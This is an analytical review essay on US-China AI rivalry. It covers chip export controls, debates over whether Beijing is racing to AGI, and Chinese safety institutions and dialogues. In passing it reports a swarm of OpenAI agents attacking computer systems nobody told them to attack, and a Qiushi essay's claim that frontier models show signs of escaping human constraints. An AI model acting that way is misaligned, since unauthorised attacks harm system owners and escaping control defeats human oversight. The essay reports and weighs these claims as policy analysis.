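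For years American officials tried to stay about two generations of chip technology ahead of China. The National Security Commission on AI, a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, recommended a lead of at least that size in 2021. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped the fixed margin and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra defends the change with a Cold War precedent. He told ChinaTalk that CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, did not aim for a fixed lead of two generations. That idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States no longer faced a rival planning to fight it.

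The 2022 rules covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rules restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so those in games consoles remained on sale. According to CSIS, officials meant to hold the thresholds constant while the rest of the world's chips improved, so that the gap between those chips and the ones China could buy would widen every year without any new rule.

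Chhabra objected to sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat below the company's best, for the same reason. In his testimony he compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization, which he regards as a historic mistake. The US government has since allowed some H200 sales. Egan and James Sanders of CNAS wrote that this decision threatens a key American advantage.

An older paper, CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, warned against such broad restrictions. It argued that the United States could no more stop China making basic chips than it had stopped Japan or Korea, and that overly broad limits would hurt Americans more than the Chinese. Supporters can accept the first point, since their target is advanced chips. The second is harder to dismiss for a policy with no stated limit, because "as large as possible" gives officials no way of knowing when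 another restriction would do more harm than good.

### The risk of war

Triolo's most serious objection is that the pursuit of a decisive lead could start a war. As AI improves, neither government will know how close the other is to AGI, and both will have heard that the first to reach it will gain a lasting strategic advantage. In The Cairo Review he imagines one side attacking the other's data centres with software or missiles. Taiwan is especially at risk because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. China has already responded to American controls by banning exports of rare earths and other minerals.

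Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That might be true once the advantage exists, but Triolo worries about the years before, when China could still hope to prevent it. Chhabra relies more on diplomacy. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had kept a channel to Beijing open and explained each step, partly to limit retaliation. This could prevent some misunderstandings, but Beijing may understand the purpose of the controls and still object to it.

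A stronger reply is that removing the controls would not remove the fear, because two countries with equal chips would each worry that the other was close to a breakthrough. Amodei gave a version of this answer in early 2025 when ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. He said that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that his worry was a race between equals. Supporters of controls still have to show that one frightened government is safer than two. That depends on whether the country that is behind has a way to strike, and China has one because of Taiwan.

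### Spending a lead on safety

By 2026 Amodei had given the lead a new purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he called on developers to slow down the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree limits on the pace of AI and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan reported. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay.

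On this view, a company far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model without losing its place. In a close race, Anthropic argues, companies feel pressure to release products before they have checked them, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chip controls would keep the lead large enough to allow time for caution. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a complete pause.

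Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but in May Anthropic was confident only that the American lead was "at least several months". If American companies lost a year and Chinese ones kept their pace, China could catch up. Anthropic believes that tighter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. That would be long enough for such a slowdown, but only if the controls work quickly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ordinary safety rules would reduce American progress by 1 or 2 per cent, against a tenfold advantage in computing power, but Amodei is asking for considerably more than ordinary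 rules.

A long slowdown therefore probably needs China's agreement, and supporters and critics disagree about whether controls make agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. Triolo thinks American policy has blocked progress on common safety rules, which cannot work without China. Salib (2026) takes a position between them in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but that the threat of throttling could persuade it to accept one that binds both countries. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to withdraw it in return. Amodei wants to negotiate but keep the controls whatever happens, which would give Beijing less reason to agree.

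## The view that China wants wide use of AI, not a race to AGI

Some specialists think the Chinese government mainly wants factories, hospitals, schools and ministries to use AI. Supporters of a large American lead usually assume instead that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who holds the first view, bases it on what Chinese developers build and what officials support. Jeffrey Ding adds that being first matters less than Americans suppose. Matt Sheehan's map of the Chinese bureaucracy also fits Chan's view, because the leadership gave its economic planners the job of coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief, works from official texts. The introduction to his Tech Policy Press interview, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, contrasts America's pursuit of "global dominance" with China's different posture.

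The idea has spread beyond China specialists. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, recounts a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a CNAS event. Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping, listening to what American laboratories predict, he would find even a tenuous American lead almost intolerable, and he asked why it had not already done more damage to relations. Xi may not believe the predictions, or he may believe them but have no easy way to act on them.

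### Three races instead of one

Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many industries at once, as electricity did. Their goal, he said, "is not to achieve AGI". He added that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and integrating AI into the physical world.

Efficiency means getting more out of limited computing power. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways for a model to use less computing power when it relates each piece of text to the others. Developers also save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, though some research finds that extreme compression makes the model worse.

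To win users, most leading Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models for free. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China is also putting AI into self-driving cars, delivery drones and robots. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data.

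Chan used investment figures to show how far China is from competing on scale. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, or Alibaba's yearly amount about every ten days. If the contest were only about computing power and AGI, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

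Chan attributes China's different course to a shortage of resources and the government's priorities. If shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies could join the American race once they have the resources, so their efficiency is poor evidence of a different aim. Chan also says that Chinese laboratories use resources efficiently to keep pace with American ones. The push for adoption is better evidence, because officials chose it. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want domestic use that they can "monitor and steer".

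China's advantage in robots may also be smaller than the production figures suggest. Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), they reported that Unitree still did about 80 per cent of its assembly by hand and had done little on software and training.

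Chan called chip controls a critical tool that has slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but warned that they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He wanted most of Washington's effort to go into American AI itself, including electricity supply, open models and computing power for university researchers.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology when businesses and public bodies across the economy learn to use it. They have to train people and reorganise work, so the gains come long after the invention, and the country that invented the technology may not gain the most. Ding found that more than ten such technologies were adopted slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through dramatic new weapons.

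A government that accepted this theory would put wide use ahead of being first, much as Beijing does in AI+. Singer and colleagues describe AI+ as a programme that aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. But Ding doubts that China is good at spreading technology. His main example of this "diffusion deficit" is cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate even though China has large cloud providers of its own. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China similarly put cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. She attributed the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies, which have preferred to run their own machines.

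Chan, by contrast, says that China's adoption strategy "is paying off". His evidence is mostly that foreign developers download Chinese models, while Ding is concerned with ordinary Chinese businesses, so they may both be right. But foreign downloads do little to make a Chinese hospital more productive, and Ding argues that this kind of productivity is what matters. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for MERICS, also warns that embracing AI fully does not guarantee success.

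### Ding's answer to Anthropic

In May 2026 Ding applied the theory to *2028*, Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls. His reply, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and questions seven of its premises:

- Transformative AI is about two years away. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and that people in AI governance have told him AGI was two years off ever since he joined the field in 2017. This is a good reason to doubt any particular date, but a weak one for expecting AGI to take another decade.
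- Its effects will spread almost at once. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new military capability into the field within weeks. Ding answers with the history of electricity and with an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they spent every Friday clearing up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their own jobs. He thinks that a whole economy or army would need far longer to adjust.
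- If Chinese models are as good as American ones, China will make better use of them. Ding cites the cloud figures and his own research, in which China lags well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry.
- The world faces a choice between democratic AI led by America and authoritarian AI led by China. Ding worries about surveillance too, but he doubts that Chinese technology would spread dictatorship any more than the internet spread democracy. He adds that the two countries' products are already mixed together. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model.
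- If a Chinese laboratory had built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Communist Party would have used it first. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a laboratory to share such a model. But the rules are vague about who must report what, and he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.
- Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ding mostly questions Anthropic's right to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That does not answer the factual claim. Chan does, by arguing that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.
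- A close race discourages responsible behaviour. Ding cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues. When teams keep their progress private, more competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at high ones.

The premise that AI's effects will spread quickly matters most for policy, because the case for chip controls depends on it. A reader objected beneath the article that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will soon improve itself, and he gives it only one paragraph. The objection is serious because AI can do part of the work of adapting a business to AI, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Ding's history is a good guide to hospitals and ministries, where thousands of people have to change their habits, but a worse one to hacking, where software can act as soon as someone runs it.

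### What the official texts contain

Neither AI+ nor the report of Xi's 2025 study session refers directly to AGI, as Chan notes in *Does China care about AGI?* The 15th Five-Year Plan does refer to it. The plan encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and then promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Schaefer calls this the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. Schaefer thinks the cautious verb "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that bigger versions of current models are the only way to more general AI. The leadership may also not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

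A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complained that AGI got less than half a sentence in the plan's 140 pages. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan pointed out that the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI at all. She takes its inclusion in only the five-year plan as a sign that officials consider it a long-term goal.

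The Chinese term 通用人工智能 may not mean AGI in the American sense. CSET published *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The translator's note explains that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. The Politburo used the term in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* similarly explained a couple of months later that it meant AI able to do many tasks, as opposed to "specialised" AI.

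In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian considers this explanation out of date. She points out that the new plan also promotes "general-purpose large models" under a separate term, 通用大模型. The drafters therefore seem to mean something else by 通用人工智能. Her argument is persuasive, though it doesn't show how capable they expect 通用人工智能 to be.

Whether the 2026 plan seems to contain a new aim also depends on the translation. The same Chinese term, which can be translated as "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", appears in the State Council's 2017 plan, in an item on mathematical models and theory. The aim looks new if the term is translated as "general-purpose AI" in the 2017 plan and "AGI" in the 2026 plan, but much less so if it is translated the same way in both.

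In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and published an essay that discussed an "intelligence explosion" as a threat to human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the essay makes it hard to argue that the idea of superhuman AI has not reached the Party at all.

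### Chips and money

In early 2025 ChinaTalk found no sign that China was gathering its scarce chips in one place, as a government in a hurry to reach AGI probably would. China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across smaller data centres, many of them underused. The industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, but the target for the projects was centres with only 1,024 chips each. The Bank of China announced about $28 billion a year in support for AI, but spread it over robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as models.

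Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke reached the same conclusion in The Wire China that September. They reported that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect AGI soon and that the leadership had not made it a national target.

The evidence on computing power has since become less clear. The Five-Year Plan includes a national network for pooling it, and officials will explore building "ultra-large" clusters. Schaefer explained in DigiChina's forum that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. That would help businesses run AI cheaply, but it would not create a single machine able to train a frontier model, as the ultra-large clusters might.

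Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence for this view. When Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. That choice makes more sense for a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years than for one that believes AGI is two years away, which would hardly turn down some of the best chips it could buy. Chan calls the effort to build a Chinese chip industry "Manhattan Project-like", and domestic chips already made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. China therefore does have a crash programme, but it is for semiconductors, which would be useful for AI+, the army and any later attempt at AGI.

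### The case that the Party wants AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Party is pursuing AGI and wide use together, and that analysts are wrong to treat them as alternatives. He says the Party now sees AGI as both attainable and necessary. In his account, using AI throughout the economy brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs in general models would let China control the technology without depending on foreigners.

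Johnson traces this aim through official steps. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted frontiers of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed Zhu's institute, whose task was to build "general intelligent agents". In 2023 the city promised computing power, data and research money for general AI, and Anhui province had its own three-year plan. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Johnson presents AI+ as the next step, because it spreads AI agents and large models through the economy, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

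He is right that the two aims can support each other, so a subsidy for factory robots does not show that officials are indifferent to AGI. The Five-Year Plan, published five months after his article, also partly supports him. Its promise to explore paths to general AI closely resembles a phrase in Beijing's municipal measures of 2023, so an idea a city had tried did move up to national policy.

But Johnson often reads AGI into broader official language. He takes an industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as proof that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, although the Five-Year Plan treats the two separately. He also treats the Alibaba chief executive's belief that AGI is certain as evidence of the Party's thinking. The local programmes have dramatic titles, but ChinaTalk's sceptic found that they emphasised healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving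 cars.

William Hannas's group at CSET looked instead at scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Its study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, found that most dealt with routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. Beijing had the greatest concentration of this work. The study concludes that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

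Many of these scientists do not expect language models alone to lead to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents their doubts and the other routes they are trying. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one such route, in which researchers expose AI to real problems in a large industrial city. Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang also reject much of the usual commentary on China's quest for AGI, and their CSET paper *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* lists common misconceptions, beginning with the Chinese term for AGI.

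Papers are good evidence of what scientists study, but not of how much the leadership would sacrifice for it, because governments fund a lot of speculative research. Hannas's work still weakens the argument that China's scattered chips show it is not racing to AGI. A researcher who expects general intelligence to come from robots or from imitating the brain may not need 100,000 chips in one building. Chan can count a robot as physical integration and Hannas can count the same robot as a step towards AGI, so we cannot tell who is right by counting robots.

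### What the companies want

ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* recommends asking what is meant by AGI, and who in China is meant, before judging how committed China is to it. The wiki has had more than two million visitors, but to its hobbyist users "AGI" mostly stands for Western glamour and a chance to make money quickly.

The heads of several leading companies mean something more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's founder called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason. Wages make up half of the world's economic output, so he believes AI able to do most of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. Robin Li of Baidu, however, thought the best AI was still far from AGI. Graylin and colleagues found in 2026 that Chinese laboratories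 generally defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

Under that definition, AGI and wide use are hard to separate, because a programme like AI+ needs AI that can do human work. Much of the argument would then be about speed and priority. Beijing may want very capable AI but be unwilling to give up other aims to get it first.

According to Qian, many Chinese scientists and company heads hope to reach AGI by starting with a model that can handle images and other inputs as well as text. They would add a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and then a robot body that can act. The results of the robot's actions would go back into training, and the cycle would repeat. Because a robot has to try things in the real world, this would be slower than the route American laboratories favour, in which AI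 writes code and runs experiments to build its own successor.

Chinese laboratories are also working on the American route. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither called this self-improvement, but others have since become more open about it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI, and jacquesthibs reported that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

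Statements by founders are good evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI, but they don't show that the state is racing for it. Companies and scientists can still influence the state. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes researchers at state-backed laboratories who present work on AGI as a contribution to AI+. Parts of the Five-Year Plan resemble earlier speeches by leading scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also operate among objects and people and adjust to them.

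The state is also taking direct stakes in these companies. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation depends partly on expected state support. The state's stake could let officials direct the laboratory most committed to AGI. It may also be ordinary industrial policy, since central and local governments are seeking shares in many start-ups.

### The call for an American Manhattan Project

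The dispute had practical consequences in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is an essay from the Chinese military's newspaper. The translator's introduction quotes the recommendation and notes how often Americans cite China as a reason to race.

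Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke criticised such proposals in The Wire China. They argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. The public evidence from that period supports them, at least about the Chinese state. Projects with 1,024 chips do not warrant an American programme on a wartime scale, and the Five-Year Plan's sentence on general AI came 16 months after the recommendation.

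A supporter could reply that China might start a secret project, or that the United States should want AGI whatever China does. Neither reply requires China to be racing already, but each would need its own defence. The army newspaper's essay shows that two Chinese military writers were thinking about AGI by January 2025, but it does not show that China had a programme to build it.

An American crash programme to beat China to AGI could also help push China into racing. The policy analyst Dean Ball said in December 2025 that he was relieved China did not seem convinced AGI was near. He feared that a government that became convinced late would go to greater lengths to catch up, possibly with dangerous results.

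### What would settle the dispute

ChinaTalk suggested watching for a sudden concentration of resources together with a change in what officials say. Several developments would count as evidence:

- The government assigns a large share of the country's best chips to one or two laboratories, or uses an ultra-large cluster mainly to train a single model.
- AGI appears in an annual work report or a ministry's plan with a deadline and a budget.
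- Regulators let leading laboratories skip the approvals that delay other companies. In 2023 Baidu had a chatbot ready in March but waited months for permission to release it to the public.
- Beijing stops laboratories from releasing their best models abroad. A government that mainly wanted foreigners to adopt Chinese AI would lose by this, though it might also do so for ordinary security reasons. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials were considering restrictions, while laboratory heads told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models.

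The best test of Chan's view would be how Chinese companies spent their money if they could buy all the chips they wanted. If they still put most of it into cheap models and robots, their present strategy would look like a choice, but if they built clusters on the American scale, it would look like the result of a shortage. Beijing's limits on the H200 already suggest that officials, at least, are not desperate for computing power.

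Official language alone won't settle whether China is racing to AGI. Qian warns that Western analysts are looking for terms that Chinese researchers have no reason to use. MiniMax had AI write most of its code without needing a theory of AGI. The share of a laboratory's research that AI carries out would be better evidence than how often 通用人工智能 appears in government plans.

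## The view that China can be a partner in managing AI risks

Some analysts want the United States and China to manage certain dangers of AI together, and their argument does not depend on whether Beijing is racing to AGI. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen or escapes its developer's control can harm people in any country, whoever built it. Supporters of cooperation also claim that influential Chinese experts share these fears and that some Chinese institutions could act on them. Carnegie and IAPS have done most of the research behind those claims. Brookings has run unofficial talks with Tsinghua University, and the Oxford Martin group looks for possible agreements.

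Few of these analysts expect a grand treaty. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot", because the United States and China have good reason to suspect each other and both want to build the most powerful systems first. He saw more hope in narrow technical work. A state sometimes wants even its adversary to have a safety technology. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared methods with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Sheehan wrote that nobody had invented an equivalent for AI, and that the two governments would have to recognise a common threat before they could share one.

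### How the worry spread in China

In his article, Sheehan traces the idea of catastrophic AI risk through Chinese research papers, speeches and official documents, and considers how much authority each author had. He found the first clear signs of the idea among elite scientists around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Without countermeasures, Gao and his colleagues wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made the same argument for years, but Gao had addressed China's top leaders on AI when he led a Politburo study session.

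That September an expert committee under the science ministry published six ethical norms for AI, one of which called for keeping AI "always under human control". The phrase reached the top of the Party two years later, when Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023.

ChatGPT had meanwhile made the subject much more prominent. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, held a day of talks on frontier AI safety. That October the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote a paper with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's committee, was another co-author. Sheehan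 explains that senior academics in China often have more say in policy than company heads, whereas executives dominate the American debate.

A few weeks later, China sent a vice-minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed the summit's declaration on frontier risks. Sheehan gives this limited weight because the declaration imposed no new duties and Beijing feared exclusion from international rule-making.

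Sheehan gives more weight to a sentence from the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting at which Party leaders set the course of economic and social policy. The leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", can also mean security, Sheehan looked at the context. The sentence appeared in a passage on public emergencies, after food, drugs and biosafety, and the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. The official commentaries were less clear. One mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" for large models.

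Sheehan's reading of the plenum is persuasive, but it concerns a single clause. He has more evidence about the scientists, though he cites the same few people repeatedly, and they disagreed. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Most Chinese technical work on safety came from universities, and the leading companies, which build the models, had published little.

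### Finding someone to talk to

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models, and other countries followed. China had no such institute when IAPS published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* in the autumn of 2024, so the paper looked for existing Chinese bodies that did similar work.

The researchers searched English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's reports and Sheehan's series on regulation. They also ran Chinese search terms through Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, then looked for the same terms on Chinese government websites. To qualify, an institution had to belong to the government or have close ties to it, and do at least one of the British and American institutes' main jobs: technical research (including tests of models), standards, or cooperation with others. If an institution did this work only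 as a sideline, the researchers required more than one sign of activity. They recommended five institutions.

| Institution | What it is | What to discuss with it |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Testing of models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Research, testing and cooperation |
| TC260 | National standards committee | Standards |
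| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua | Cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed research laboratory | Cooperation |

The list omits two important bodies, Gao's Peng Cheng Laboratory and the CAC. The laboratory has close links to the military. IAPS considered the CAC an undesirable partner because of its role in censorship, especially if cooperation might involve transferring technology with military uses. Yet companies need the CAC's approval before they can offer generative AI to the public, so it is the body most likely to stop the release of a dangerous model. The institutions that are easiest to talk to therefore lack the power to block a release, which matches Sheehan's warning about Chinese officials in general.

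IAPS also recorded what these institutions count as safety. FlagEval, the Beijing Academy's testing platform, includes questions about whether a model would help with cyberattacks or other crimes, and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". A set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In September 2024 TC260 published a voluntary framework that lists the loss of human control among the risks of AI. Its February 2024 guidance for testing generative AI had encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but the committee left those risks out when it drafted a more authoritative national standard based on that guidance.

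The search was systematic, but it looked for Chinese versions of a British and American design, so it could miss a ministry office that manages dangerous technology in some other way and never uses the words "AI safety". It also found bodies that seemed aimed at foreigners, such as the Chinese AI Safety Network, which had a website only in English.

### CnAISDA

China announced its own counterpart, CnAISDA, in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and went through hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents to find out what it was.

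Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, so IAPS had identified most of the right institutions. The unexpected member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that coordinates the semiconductor association, does work for the military industry and had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide support services or represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name.

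A small group of well-connected experts had worked towards such a body for years. They included Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. After the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first foreign institutes, they wanted an organisation that could take part in the new international discussions and still fit into Chinese politics. A network suited both purposes. With a network, the government did not have to choose among the parts of the Chinese state that were competing to lead on AI.

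CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do, and it places no requirements on Chinese developers. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear, but Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of official support credible. They think the government backed it mainly to secure a place in international discussions, while the experts who run it seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. Even if the association started as diplomacy, it could still lead the government to listen more to those experts.

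Singer and colleagues also suggest that Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo may show the group's influence. That is speculative, because DigiChina's eight specialists disagreed about how much of the speech was new.

### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found that some Chinese newspapers covered these statements but the government did not respond to them. The government did respond within days to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which proposed both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China.

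A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the nationalist Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Editorials there and in China Daily argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and use the resulting lead to write global safety rules without China. They also accused American AI companies of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulations that would keep out domestic competitors.

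Sheehan and Zhuang noticed that these attacks hardly touched on the idea of slowing down and mostly concerned the way Amodei and others talk about China. They argue that if an essay contains both a policy proposal and an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. The government's silence over the summer fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Amodei's essay also attracted far more attention than the earlier statements.

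The reaction outside the government was less hostile, though cooler than Amodei would have liked. Much of the coverage in the technology and business press simply described American executives' positions. Some sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in a slowdown as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is not embracing the idea.

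They separate scepticism from rejection because the two call for different policies. If Chinese experts rejected any slowdown as an American plot, a better proposal would achieve nothing. Sceptics who distrust Amodei might listen to someone else, and those who think a slowdown is unworkable might change their minds if engineers found a way to monitor it. American critics have raised similar doubts without anyone concluding that the United States has ruled out cooperation.

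The distinction is sensible, but the most encouraging evidence for it comes from private conversations. Readers cannot tell how many people expressed interest in slowing down or how close those people are to decision-making. Experts who will discuss the subject with Carnegie are also probably more open to it than their colleagues.

The *Qiushi* essay on an "intelligence explosion", *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, appeared the same month and is easier to assess because it is public. It also warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Gao had made much the same argument in an engineering journal in 2021, but publishing the argument in *Qiushi* makes the subject safer for officials to raise. However,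 the essay contains no orders for ministries, and it presents the danger as a problem of global governance, where China wants more influence anyway.

### From unofficial talks to an incident channel

Scholars and retired officials began talking about AI well before the two governments did. In 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security, and had held ten rounds by July 2024. Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings, published a joint article in December 2020 on how the two countries could reduce the risks of AI.

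A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together scientists from China and the West. Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended its first meeting in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants signed a statement recommending red lines for AI developers. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that many international developers made at a summit in Seoul.

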